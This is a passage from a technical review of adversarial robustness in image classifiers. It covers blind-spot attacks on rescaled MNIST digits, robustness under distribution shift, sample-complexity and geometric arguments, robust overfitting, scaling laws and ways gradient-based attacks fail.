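On Fashion-MNIST, the effect is smaller but still large. At α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, attack success rises from 6.40% to 62.60%, or to 55.95% under the stricter criterion, while clean accuracy stays at about 86%.

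Zhang and colleagues also attacked networks trained with certified defences, which minimise a provable upper limit on the loss within each training image's perturbation ball. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, rescaling the images with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 raised attack success against a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method from 2.15% to 86.35% (80.7% under the stricter criterion). On Fashion-MNIST, the rate rose from 6.85% to 69.95%. Attack success against a method by Sinha and colleagues, tested with a Euclidean budget of 2, rose from 12.2% to 58.9% on MNIST and from 31.4% to 69.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Rescaling changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in all four cases.

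A certificate covers only the ball around one image, so these results don't contradict it. A verifier would fail to certify a vulnerable rescaled image. But the results mean that a high certified score on the usual test set is little reassurance about slightly greyer images.

### Problems with the distance explanation

The rescaled images are hardly any farther from the training data by Zhang and colleagues' own measure. They compared the distances before and after rescaling, with α = 0.7 and β = 0 for MNIST, and found the differences too small to detect reliably. At this setting, the attack success rate on MNIST was 98.60%, ten times the original rate. They conclude that such inputs are hard to detect. But the finding also undermines the explanation that the attacks succeed because the images lie farther from the training data, since a measure that barely changes cannot account for a tenfold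 rise in attack success.

The images may really be far from the training data, and the network's features may be too insensitive to contrast to register the distance. That would fit the stable clean accuracy. It would also weaken the other main piece of evidence, the charts of attack success against distance, because they rely on the same kind of features.

The attack also goes beyond what adversarial training was meant to resist, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If rescaling lifts a black pixel from 0 to 0.15 and the attacker then raises it by 0.3, it ends up at 0.45, although training allowed for a change of only 0.3. They reply that limited training data can guarantee robustness only near the training images, so blind spots are almost inevitable in complex datasets. They estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's test images already lie in blind spots. This estimate seems to be based on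 how many of the images are easy to attack. If so, the figure does not establish that the training data cover those images poorly, though it can be interpreted that way.

### Pixel thresholds

For MNIST there is a more specific explanation. Mądry and colleagues inspected two of their robust networks, including the one that Zhang and colleagues later attacked. Of the 32 filters in the first layer, the trained networks used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters responds to one pixel at a time. Its output is zero up to a threshold brightness and rises linearly above it. If the threshold is higher than the budget, an attacker cannot change the filter's output by brightening a black pixel. The networks learned these thresholds through adversarial training.

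Thresholding suits MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed an idealised version in which every value is exactly −1 or 1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. They also put fixed thresholds at ε and 1 − ε into the first layer of a real network. On MNIST, ordinary training of this network gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for a perturbation budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, where intermediate values are common, the thresholds made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that many of the successful defences on MNIST work by thresholding.

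In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of rounding alone by rounding the pixels before passing them to an ordinary network. Reducing its accuracy to 50% took a perturbation of 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. At the standard budget of 0.3, however, its accuracy was only 64%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network, so adversarial training had provided some robustness beyond what rounding gives. Thresholds also do not make every design robust. When Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

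Mądry and colleagues do not state the values of the learned thresholds. Suppose the lowest is just above 0.3, the lowest position that blocks every allowed change to a black pixel. At α = 0.7 and β = 0, the background starts at 0.15, and the attacker can raise it to 0.45, or to 0.36 under the stricter criterion. Both values are above the threshold, so the perturbation now reaches the rest of the network. At β = 0.15, the background starts at 0.30, just below the threshold, and almost any increase gets through. The ink here is still at 1.00, as in the original image, so the attacker gains freedom only in the background.

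The same assumption explains why clean accuracy holds up. The rescaled background is at or below 0.30 in every row of the table, so these filters still output zero for it unless someone attacks the image.

If the background is what matters, attack success should depend on the highest value a background pixel can reach, which is its rescaled brightness plus the budget. The thirteen success rates in the table follow the order of these values exactly. The rate is 9.70% when the highest value is 0.30, 15.20% at 0.32, 52.30% at 0.34, 75.20% at 0.35, 82.45% at 0.36 and 99.95% at 0.51. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, but it can be seen by adding their brightness and budget figures.

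Schott and colleagues found that accuracy on unmodified digits fell to 50% at a perturbation of 0.34. This closely matches the blind-spot attack, which succeeds on 52.30% of images when the background can reach 0.34. The two studies used different attacks and counted errors differently, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that on MNIST the blind-spot attack works much like an ordinary attack with a slightly larger perturbation limit, where the part that turns the background grey isn't counted.

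The pattern alone does not prove that thresholds are responsible. The nine success rates for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network follow the same order, from 2.15% at 0.10 to 86.35% at 0.20, and nobody has reported threshold filters in that network. The Fashion-MNIST rates for PGD training also follow it, apart from one pair that differs by less than a point. Any network that has learned to ignore only small departures from black might behave this way. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports many threshold filters, each with a single non-zero weight, in a robust MNIST network, but no consistent relation between their number and the network's performance.

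Zhang and colleagues were right about coverage in a narrow sense. The training digits all had black backgrounds, so the training did not teach the network to resist changes that took the background much above 0.3. But this gap involves only background brightness, and a better-placed threshold could close much of it. For pixels that start out purely black or white, any threshold between 0.51 and 0.64 would separate background from ink in all seven rows of the table under the stricter criterion. The attack on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that blind spots are inevitable for photographs, which have no standard background and gain little from thresholds.

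### Generated images

A generative model can produce valid new images that differ from the training set in more than contrast. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a generator that turns random numbers and a class label into a picture of that class. They then searched for numbers that produced pictures a defended classifier would get wrong. The search stayed close to a random starting point so that the pictures would vary, and it required a second classifier, trained with the generator, to recognise the intended class.

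A picture made without a starting image may not show the intended class, so Song and colleagues asked five people to label each picture and counted a success only if the majority chose that class. On MNIST, 85.2% of the attacks on the network by Mądry and colleagues succeeded, while the best published perturbation attack succeeded on 10.4% of test images. For an adversarially trained classifier of celebrity faces, the rates were 91.1% and 20.5%. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the search was not limited to particular pictures, while the perturbation attack had to work on a given test image. Song and colleagues note that their attack does not break the original defence, because it assumes a different threat model.

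Zhang and colleagues interpret this attack as a way of finding blind spots. The match is loose because the network classifies an input in a blind spot correctly until someone perturbs it, but it misclassifies most of these pictures even without a perturbation. A variant of the attack that adds a small perturbation to the generated picture is a closer match, but its success rate on MNIST was almost the same, at 85.0%.

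The same architecture without adversarial training correctly classified 95.1% of the pictures that had fooled the robust MNIST network and that people had confirmed as valid. Another adversarially trained network classified 93.7% of them correctly. The pictures were therefore not especially difficult, and most of the errors were specific to the network under attack. A lack of similar training images does not seem to be the whole explanation, because other networks trained on the same digits should then have failed on many more of the pictures.

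### Robustness under natural shifts

The rescaling attack was tested only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test on photographs. They collected 706 robust models, mostly trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and attacked them on images that differ from the training set in 23 ways. These include newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, and 15 corruptions such as blur, fog and low contrast. They computed a new attack for each altered image, with the same budget as in training.

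Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against max-norm attacks, 20 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against Euclidean attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. In the first group, some changes caused much larger drops, including 32 points for low contrast, 30 for fog and 38 for renditions.

These changes also lower clean accuracy, so part of the loss in robust accuracy is ordinary misclassification. For the model with the highest robust accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% and robust accuracy from 70.7% to 44.4%. Among correctly classified images, attacks therefore succeeded on about 24% of normal ones and 42% of altered ones. The idea of uncovered inputs predicts this increase, though it is far smaller than on rescaled MNIST digits.

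The figures for contrast and fog need a further correction. Lower contrast and fog both bring pixel values closer together, but the attacker's budget stays at 8/255, so each perturbation is larger relative to the remaining differences between pixels. Zhang and colleagues designed their stricter criterion to remove this effect, but Li and colleagues don't use a similar one. The effect may account for some of the 32 points lost under low contrast.

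Robustness on normal images is still a good predictor of robustness on altered ones. For most of the changes, a straight line explains over 90% of the variation between models, though the fit is weaker for fog, contrast, noise and renditions. More robust models lose more percentage points, which Li and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. But the best CIFAR-10 model keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy under these changes (63%) than the weakest one they list, which starts at 43.3% and keeps 58% of that. Extending the lines to a model with perfect robustness on normal images gives about 66% robust accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images and 43% on altered ImageNet images, though this extrapolates far beyond any model they tested.

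More recent work often tests related questions. *Generalist++* (2025) compares adversarially trained networks on corrupted CIFAR images, but it measures how well they classify those images, not how well they resist attacks on them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) verifies ordinarily trained classifiers against natural changes alone. For one classifier, its method certified 76 of 100 images against a small shear (a slant of the image), but only 4 when the allowed shear doubled.

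Changed conditions can also hinder the attacker. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested adversarial patches on driving scenes unlike those used to design them. The attack success rate rose for some object-recognition models and fell for others, in one case from 57.7% to 35.4%. These patches were fixed in advance. But an attacker who knows the model can compute a new perturbation for each scene, as in the benchmark by Li and colleagues.

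### More data and augmentation

One remedy for poor coverage is to train on more varied images, for example through augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Zhang and colleagues expected augmentation to remove some blind spots, but argued that nobody can list every valid image in advance.

The benchmark results broadly agree. Li and colleagues compared each model's robustness on altered images with what the straight-line trend predicts from its robustness on normal images. Extra training data, real or synthetic, raised robustness and brought models above the trend. Advanced augmentation also raised robustness on altered images, but all the methods except one left models below the trend, so less of their overall gain in robustness carried over than expected.

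The adversarial training method HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. Some models trained with advanced augmentation had a similar but smaller drop.

Data augmentation without adversarial training gives almost no protection against attacks. One method, which ranked first in a comparison of accuracy on corrupted images, correctly classified 83.5% of the altered CIFAR-10 images, well ahead of the best adversarially trained models. Its accuracy on the same images fell to 0.5% under attack.

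Adding known failures to the training set has a similar limit. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training quickly defends a classifier against images made with Song and colleagues' method, which keeps the generator fixed during the attack. The defence fails when the attacker keeps training the generator against the updated classifier, because the generator then produces new images that fool it.

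## Why robustness on training inputs carries over poorly to new ones

An adversarially trained network can resist almost every attack on its training images and still fail on many test images under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found that their network classified almost all training images correctly under PGD attack but only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the errors occurred only under attack. On MNIST the gap was small, and robust accuracy on test images was around 90%.

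The CIFAR-10 result also helps identify the cause. The training attack failed on the training images, so the network was large enough and trained long enough to become robust on them. The same attack succeeded on nearly half of the test images that the network classified correctly, so a weak training attack cannot explain these failures. They occurred because training did not cover those inputs, which leaves the question of why robustness needs so much more coverage than ordinary accuracy does.

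### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt and colleagues studied this question in a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose centres are θ and −θ. Each example is the centre of its class plus Gaussian noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

Here *y* is the label, *d* the number of values in an input and σ the size of the noise. The centre has length √*d*, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. σ may be as large as *c* · *d*^(1/4), where *c* is a small constant. When *d* is large, a single value is therefore mostly noise, and only the sum over many values reveals the class.

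One labelled example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a list of weights *w*, and classifies new inputs by the sign of *w*·*x*. The centre contributes about *d* to the score of a new input from the first class. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a random amount of about σ²√*d*. At the largest permitted noise this is *c*²*d*, which is small compared with *d*.

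An attacker who can change each value by ε avoids this cancellation. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, and since the weights are mostly noise, this sum is about 0.8σ*d*. Averaging *n* examples divides the noise in the weights by √*n*, so the attacker's gain from it falls to about 0.8εσ*d*/√*n*. To keep this well below *d*, the learner needs *n* to be some multiple of ε²σ². At the largest permitted noise, σ² is proportional to √*d*, so the requirement becomes

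$$n \approx C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has *d* = 150,528 values. If inputs of this size are scattered around a class centre with entries of 1 or −1, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 9.85 (half of *d*^(1/4)), a classifier built from one example has an error rate below 0.01%. But if an attacker can change each value by 0.25, the classifier gets almost every input wrong. A classifier built from the average of ten examples has an error rate below 0.01% even under this attack.

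Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better. This proof assumes that the entries of the centre are drawn from a standard normal distribution. After *n* examples, the learner has a best estimate *z* of the centre, and given those examples, new examples of the two classes will scatter around *z* and −*z*. If no entry of *z* is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract *z* from every example of the first class and add it to every example of the second. The learner then has no way to distinguish the two classes, so its accuracy is no better than chance. With few examples, the entries of *z* are about √*n*/σ in size, and the largest is about √(2 ln *d*) times that. The attack therefore works as long as *n* is below a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d*.

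This bound applies to any learner, including neural networks, however much computing time it has. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose, because one fixed perturbation per class is enough.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the data form round Gaussian clouds, which images do not. Schmidt and colleagues' other model uses idealised black-and-white images, for which rounding the pixel values protects against attack. In that model, one example is enough for both ordinary accuracy and robustness. Two datasets can therefore require the same number of examples for ordinary accuracy but very different numbers for robustness.

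Experiments on real images are at least consistent with the Gaussian model. Networks were trained on different-sized subsets of image datasets, including SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

More training data does not necessarily improve an adversarially trained model's clean accuracy. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) analyses settings where more data can help or hurt, and cites an earlier proof that more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one.

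### Balls around training points

Geometry gives another reason why training data may cover too little. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) make the common assumption that natural data lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, but handwriting varies in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke width. To resist every perturbation of every possible digit, a classifier has to be right at all points within ε of the surface, a region called a tube. Adversarial training only trains the classifier on the balls of radius ε around the training examples.

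For *n* training points on a *k*-dimensional surface of volume *V*, with perturbations measured by the Euclidean norm, the share of the tube that the balls fill is at most

$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon^{k}}{V}\cdot\frac{v_d}{v_{d-k}}$$

where *v*ₘ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *m* dimensions. The proof assumes that the surface has a finite volume and that ε is small enough for the tube not to run into itself.

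For a two-dimensional sheet the formula simplifies to 2π*n*ε²/(*dV*). Suppose the sheet is a square with sides of 20, the budget is 1, and 225 training points lie on the sheet in a regular grid. The balls around these points cover practically the whole sheet, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. But they fill at most 3.5% of the tube in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500.

A point at distance ε directly above a training example is on the edge of that example's ball, and any sideways move takes it outside. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, so nearly all of it lies outside the balls.

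Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state that their argument concerns a method that guarantees correct answers inside the balls and may behave arbitrarily elsewhere, so it does not show that a network is vulnerable in 99.3% of the tube. Real networks do not behave arbitrarily outside the balls. The 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images is low, but it is robustness around images that the network was not trained on.

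They also compared this idealised ball-based method with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. For two flat, parallel *k*-dimensional sheets, the ball-based method needs at least 2^(*k*/2) times as many examples to be equally robust, or about 1,000 times as many for *k* = 20. A point well above one sheet may be outside every ball, but its nearest training example is usually on the correct sheet.

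Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found support for this in an experiment with two-dimensional sheets. They trained networks on 450 grid points using PGD with a budget of 1, then attacked points in the middle of the grid squares, as far from the training data as possible. Perturbations smaller than 1 still fooled the networks, and the size needed shrank as the researchers added dimensions. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped, especially with few extra dimensions, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

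On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, while the robust network by Mądry and colleagues fell to 0%. That comparison favours the nearest-neighbour classifier because the attack targeted the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled that classifier but not the network. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), tries to give networks the nearest-neighbour advantage by replacing the balls used in training with Voronoi cells, the regions closest to each training point. This removes the need to choose a budget in advance.

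### How large a network robustness can require

A network could also be too small to be robust everywhere, even with unlimited data. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) assume that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart. This guarantees that some classifier resists every perturbation smaller than ε, but that classifier may have to be enormous.

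A ReLU network can be robust to perturbations smaller than ε/2 on its training set with a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of training examples times the input dimension. But Li and colleagues proved that robustness on new inputs can require a number of weights that grows exponentially with the dimension, even when a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly.

The construction places points on a regular grid in every dimension except the last. A coin toss determines whether each point moves slightly up or down in the last dimension, and the direction determines its class. Without an attacker, classification is easy because a plane through the middle separates the two classes. But an attacker can push every point back onto that plane, leaving only its grid position to identify its class. A robust classifier must therefore store the result of nearly every coin toss. With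 11 dimensions and ε = 0.1, there are already 5¹⁰ tosses, or about 10 million.

The theorem requires the data to give reasonable weight to the whole grid, and it only proves that such difficult classes exist. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, more than poor training algorithms, explains low robust accuracy in practice, but the construction cannot establish this for natural images, whose labels are not random.

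If the data lie on a *k*-dimensional surface, a network size exponential in roughly *k* is enough, and in the worst case necessary. This is more encouraging, since MNIST seems to need only about 10 dimensions. However, the result applies only to perturbations along the surface, while the argument about tubes and balls concerns perturbations that leave it.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) applies related reasoning to ordinary training. If robust patterns are much harder to fit than simple ones, a network trained only to fit clean data will learn only the simple ones.

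### Robust overfitting

Some of the gap comes from training for too long. Ordinary image networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, even after they fit the training set perfectly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks do get worse. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the 100th pass through the training set, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell while robustness on the training images kept rising, an effect they called robust overfitting.

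The table gives robust accuracy on test images under a PGD attack with the max norm. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The results in the first column are slightly optimistic because they come from the epoch that scored best on the test set. The ImageNet result at the end of training also varied by about nine points over the last few epochs.

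Early stopping improved robust accuracy as much as several years of new methods had. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues matched it using plain PGD training with early stopping. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

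None of several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and data augmentation, clearly beat early stopping. Training with additional unlabelled images was a partial exception, giving better results at some epochs but fluctuating widely. Larger networks also overfitted. Even the best epoch on CIFAR-10 reached only 56.8% robust accuracy, so early stopping leaves most of the problem unsolved.

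### Hard training examples

Part of the overfitting seems to come from a minority of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty, measured by how often a network misclassified them during training. Robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise at about epoch 100 of adversarial training, just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change.

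They then trained networks without one of these groups.

| Training images left out | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Leaving out a fifth of the data improved robustness by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Leaving out more reduced the robustness gain.

Lee and colleagues conclude that networks memorise the hard images. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one trained only on the other 45,000 scored 0%. This contrast partly reflects how they chose the hard images, which were the ones that networks get wrong. Stronger evidence comes from training on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images. With ordinary training, the two sets gave almost the same clean accuracy (77.60% and 78.46%). With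 adversarial training, the hardest images gave a clean accuracy of 19.92% and a robust accuracy of 8.68%, the latter worse than guessing, while the easiest gave 61.63% and 39.56%. The hard images therefore contain patterns that help to classify new images, but apparently very few of these patterns survive an attack.

A two-class linear model shows why an attack makes hard examples much harder. An example's influence on the weights depends on how far the predicted probability of its correct class falls short of 1. If an attack lowers the margin by 1, this shortfall rises from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy example with a margin of 4, and from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard example with a margin of 1. The hard example's influence therefore grows by a much larger amount.

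Lee and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that adding hard examples always lowers robust accuracy. The proof depends mostly on their assumption that hard examples contain only fragile patterns and a feature that is robust in training but not on new data. In practice, they propose softening the labels of hard images, so that the network is trained to have less than full confidence in the labelled class. In a test on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy about as much as removing the images did, and it lowered clean accuracy less.

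Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* that much longer training made networks without adversarial training more robust. Their explanation uses the same surface as the covering argument. Data vary a lot along the surface and very little away from it, and gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the data vary little. If the classes overlap along the surface, the network needs the directions away from it to separate them robustly, but ordinary training stops before it has learned them. Second-order methods, which adjust the step size for each direction, also improved robustness. The theory covers only logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates under adversarial training.

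### Fragile features and quirks of one network

Researchers also disagree about what an adversarial perturbation exploits. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the class of new images but that a small perturbation can change. On this view, an adversarial example is evidence that the network learned something true about the data that people cannot see.

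In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the main experiments behind this claim. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still classified 62.0% of the ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes.

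They then repeated the experiment using perturbations that fooled the original network but not other networks trained in the same way. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 11.3%, barely above chance. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs and describe them as irregular blind spots specific to one network.

To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more networks from different random starting weights. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the average prediction of these four networks, and divided this by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks also classify the image as the new class, and a value near 0 means their average prediction barely changes. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10, for the budgets where they reported it.

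| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network were therefore bugs. The higher percentages in the last column do not mean that adversarial training adds bugs, because fewer attacks on that network succeed. At 5/255, the attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.7% and the adversarially trained network's only to 78.8%, so bugs affected roughly 13% of test images for the ordinary network and 4% for the adversarially trained one.

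The distinction matters because a remedy can reduce bugs without making fragile features harder to change. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Used without adversarial training, it reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the perturbation needed to change the fragile features stayed the same, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was still below 1%.

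The 0.10 threshold is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds. Agreement between networks also may not indicate a real feature, because all five networks learned from the same images and share the same gaps in coverage. All five could be weak on an input that falls in one of these gaps, and the measure would then count that weakness as a feature of the data.

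### Gains from more data and larger models

If coverage is the problem, more images should help, and generative models can now supply them by the million. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much they help on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the loss:

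$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, but *E* remains no matter how large both become. In the fitted formula, *B* and *E* depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. Earlier work had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point more than the previous leader, which had 267 million weights and the same computing budget. With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, a record at the time, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The 2017 network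 by Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under a weaker attack.

Further gains seem to require far more computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the kind available in 2024. This is almost a billion times the computation used for the record, so the estimate extrapolates very far. It also assumes that architectures and training methods do not improve.

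It is unclear whether 73.71% is still the best result on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, reach only 64%, so it does not settle the question. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse Swin-L with a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. That robust accuracy is far above the 37.3% that Rice and colleagues reached in 2020, although the two figures come from different attacks. ImageNet scores are not comparable with CIFAR-10 scores, because the usual ImageNet budget is half as large. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models in the comparison, 29 used no extra training data.

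For networks without adversarial training, model size seems to matter more for robustness than the amount of training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate was about 3 points lower with ten times as much data, and about 13 points lower with a model ten times as large. The larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected dataset and outperformed models trained on about 155 times as much data.

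These attacks were visible changes such as geometric masks, artistic styles and image corruptions, with no norm limiting their size, so the figures are weak evidence of how networks handle small worst-case perturbations. However, Zimmerli and colleagues found that networks trained on masked images learned to cope with masks of new shapes but not with masks in new colours.

### Failures that people share

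Some of the remaining failures on CIFAR-10 may occur because the attacked images are hard to recognize, rather than because of a flaw in the network. After AutoAttack, the record network by Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 632 expected from its clean accuracy. Three members of the research team tried to classify the attacked versions and got about 36% of them wrong on average. They did much better on the originals of the same images, so the perturbations had made the images harder for people too.

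Three people and GPT-4 classified each attacked image. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, or 28% of the failures. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, while the rest showed nothing clear.

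Three raters from the same team are too few for a precise estimate, and small, blurry CIFAR-10 pictures are probably easier to make unrecognisable than larger photographs. But the result gives a rough limit on how many of the network's failures invalid images can explain. Excluding those images raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the network still fails on 1,902 images that people could recognise. Preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training can also create invalid images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network to label a picture a horse when it no longer looks like one.

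## Perturbations that gradient attacks miss

More training data helps only with errors that the training attack can find, because the network never trains on the perturbations that the attack misses. A tester who uses the same attack will also miss these perturbations and report a robust accuracy that is too high.

### How a search can fail

A PGD run may run out of steps, or end on a local peak of the loss where the prediction is still correct. Restarting from other random points helps if enough of them lead to an adversarial example. If one start succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent starts all fail is

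$$(1-p)^n$$

If each independent random start has a probability *p* of 1% of finding an adversarial perturbation, the chance that every start misses is 90% with ten starts, 37% with 100 and almost zero with 1,000. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is still 90% with 100,000 starts.

The attack can also stall where the loss is flat. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is tiny, but at a margin above about 104, the gradient is too small for a 32-bit number and rounds to zero. Defensive distillation, an early defence, had good results because its scores were very large. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that it seemed to reduce attack success to 0.5%, but that an attack by Carlini and Wagner later succeeded on every image. Flat areas like these,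 the zero-gradient ramp described earlier, and gradients that point the wrong way are all forms of gradient masking.

Even a good climb can fail, because PGD maximises the loss and a high loss does not always mean a wrong prediction. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 (ln 2) guarantees a correct prediction, since the correct class has more than half of the probability. A loss above 2.30 (ln 10) guarantees an error, since the correct class has less than a tenth and some other class must have more. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two perturbations of the same image:

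| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First perturbation | 30% | 20% | 1.20 | Right |
| Second perturbation | 35% | 57% | 1.06 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy loss can miss a perturbation that causes a misclassification, because a perturbation that fails can have a higher loss. With three classes, for example, one perturbation might give the correct class a probability of 0.34 and the other two 0.33 each, while a second gives the correct class 0.48 and one wrong class 0.52. The losses are 1.08 and 0.73, so the attack selects the first perturbation, although only the second causes a misclassification. The loss on a correctly classified input can be as high as ln K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 1.10 for three classes and 6.91 for 1,000, so there is much more room for such mistakes with 1,000 classes.

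### Single-step training

Multi-step attacks make training several times slower, so many researchers have tried to train with one-step attacks instead. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that the training objective then has two very different solutions. In one, the network resists every perturbation in the ball. In the other, which they call degenerate, the loss is high somewhere in the ball but the one-step attack does not get there:

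$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{one-step}},\, y)\ \ll\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The training loss is close to zero in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer the robust solution.

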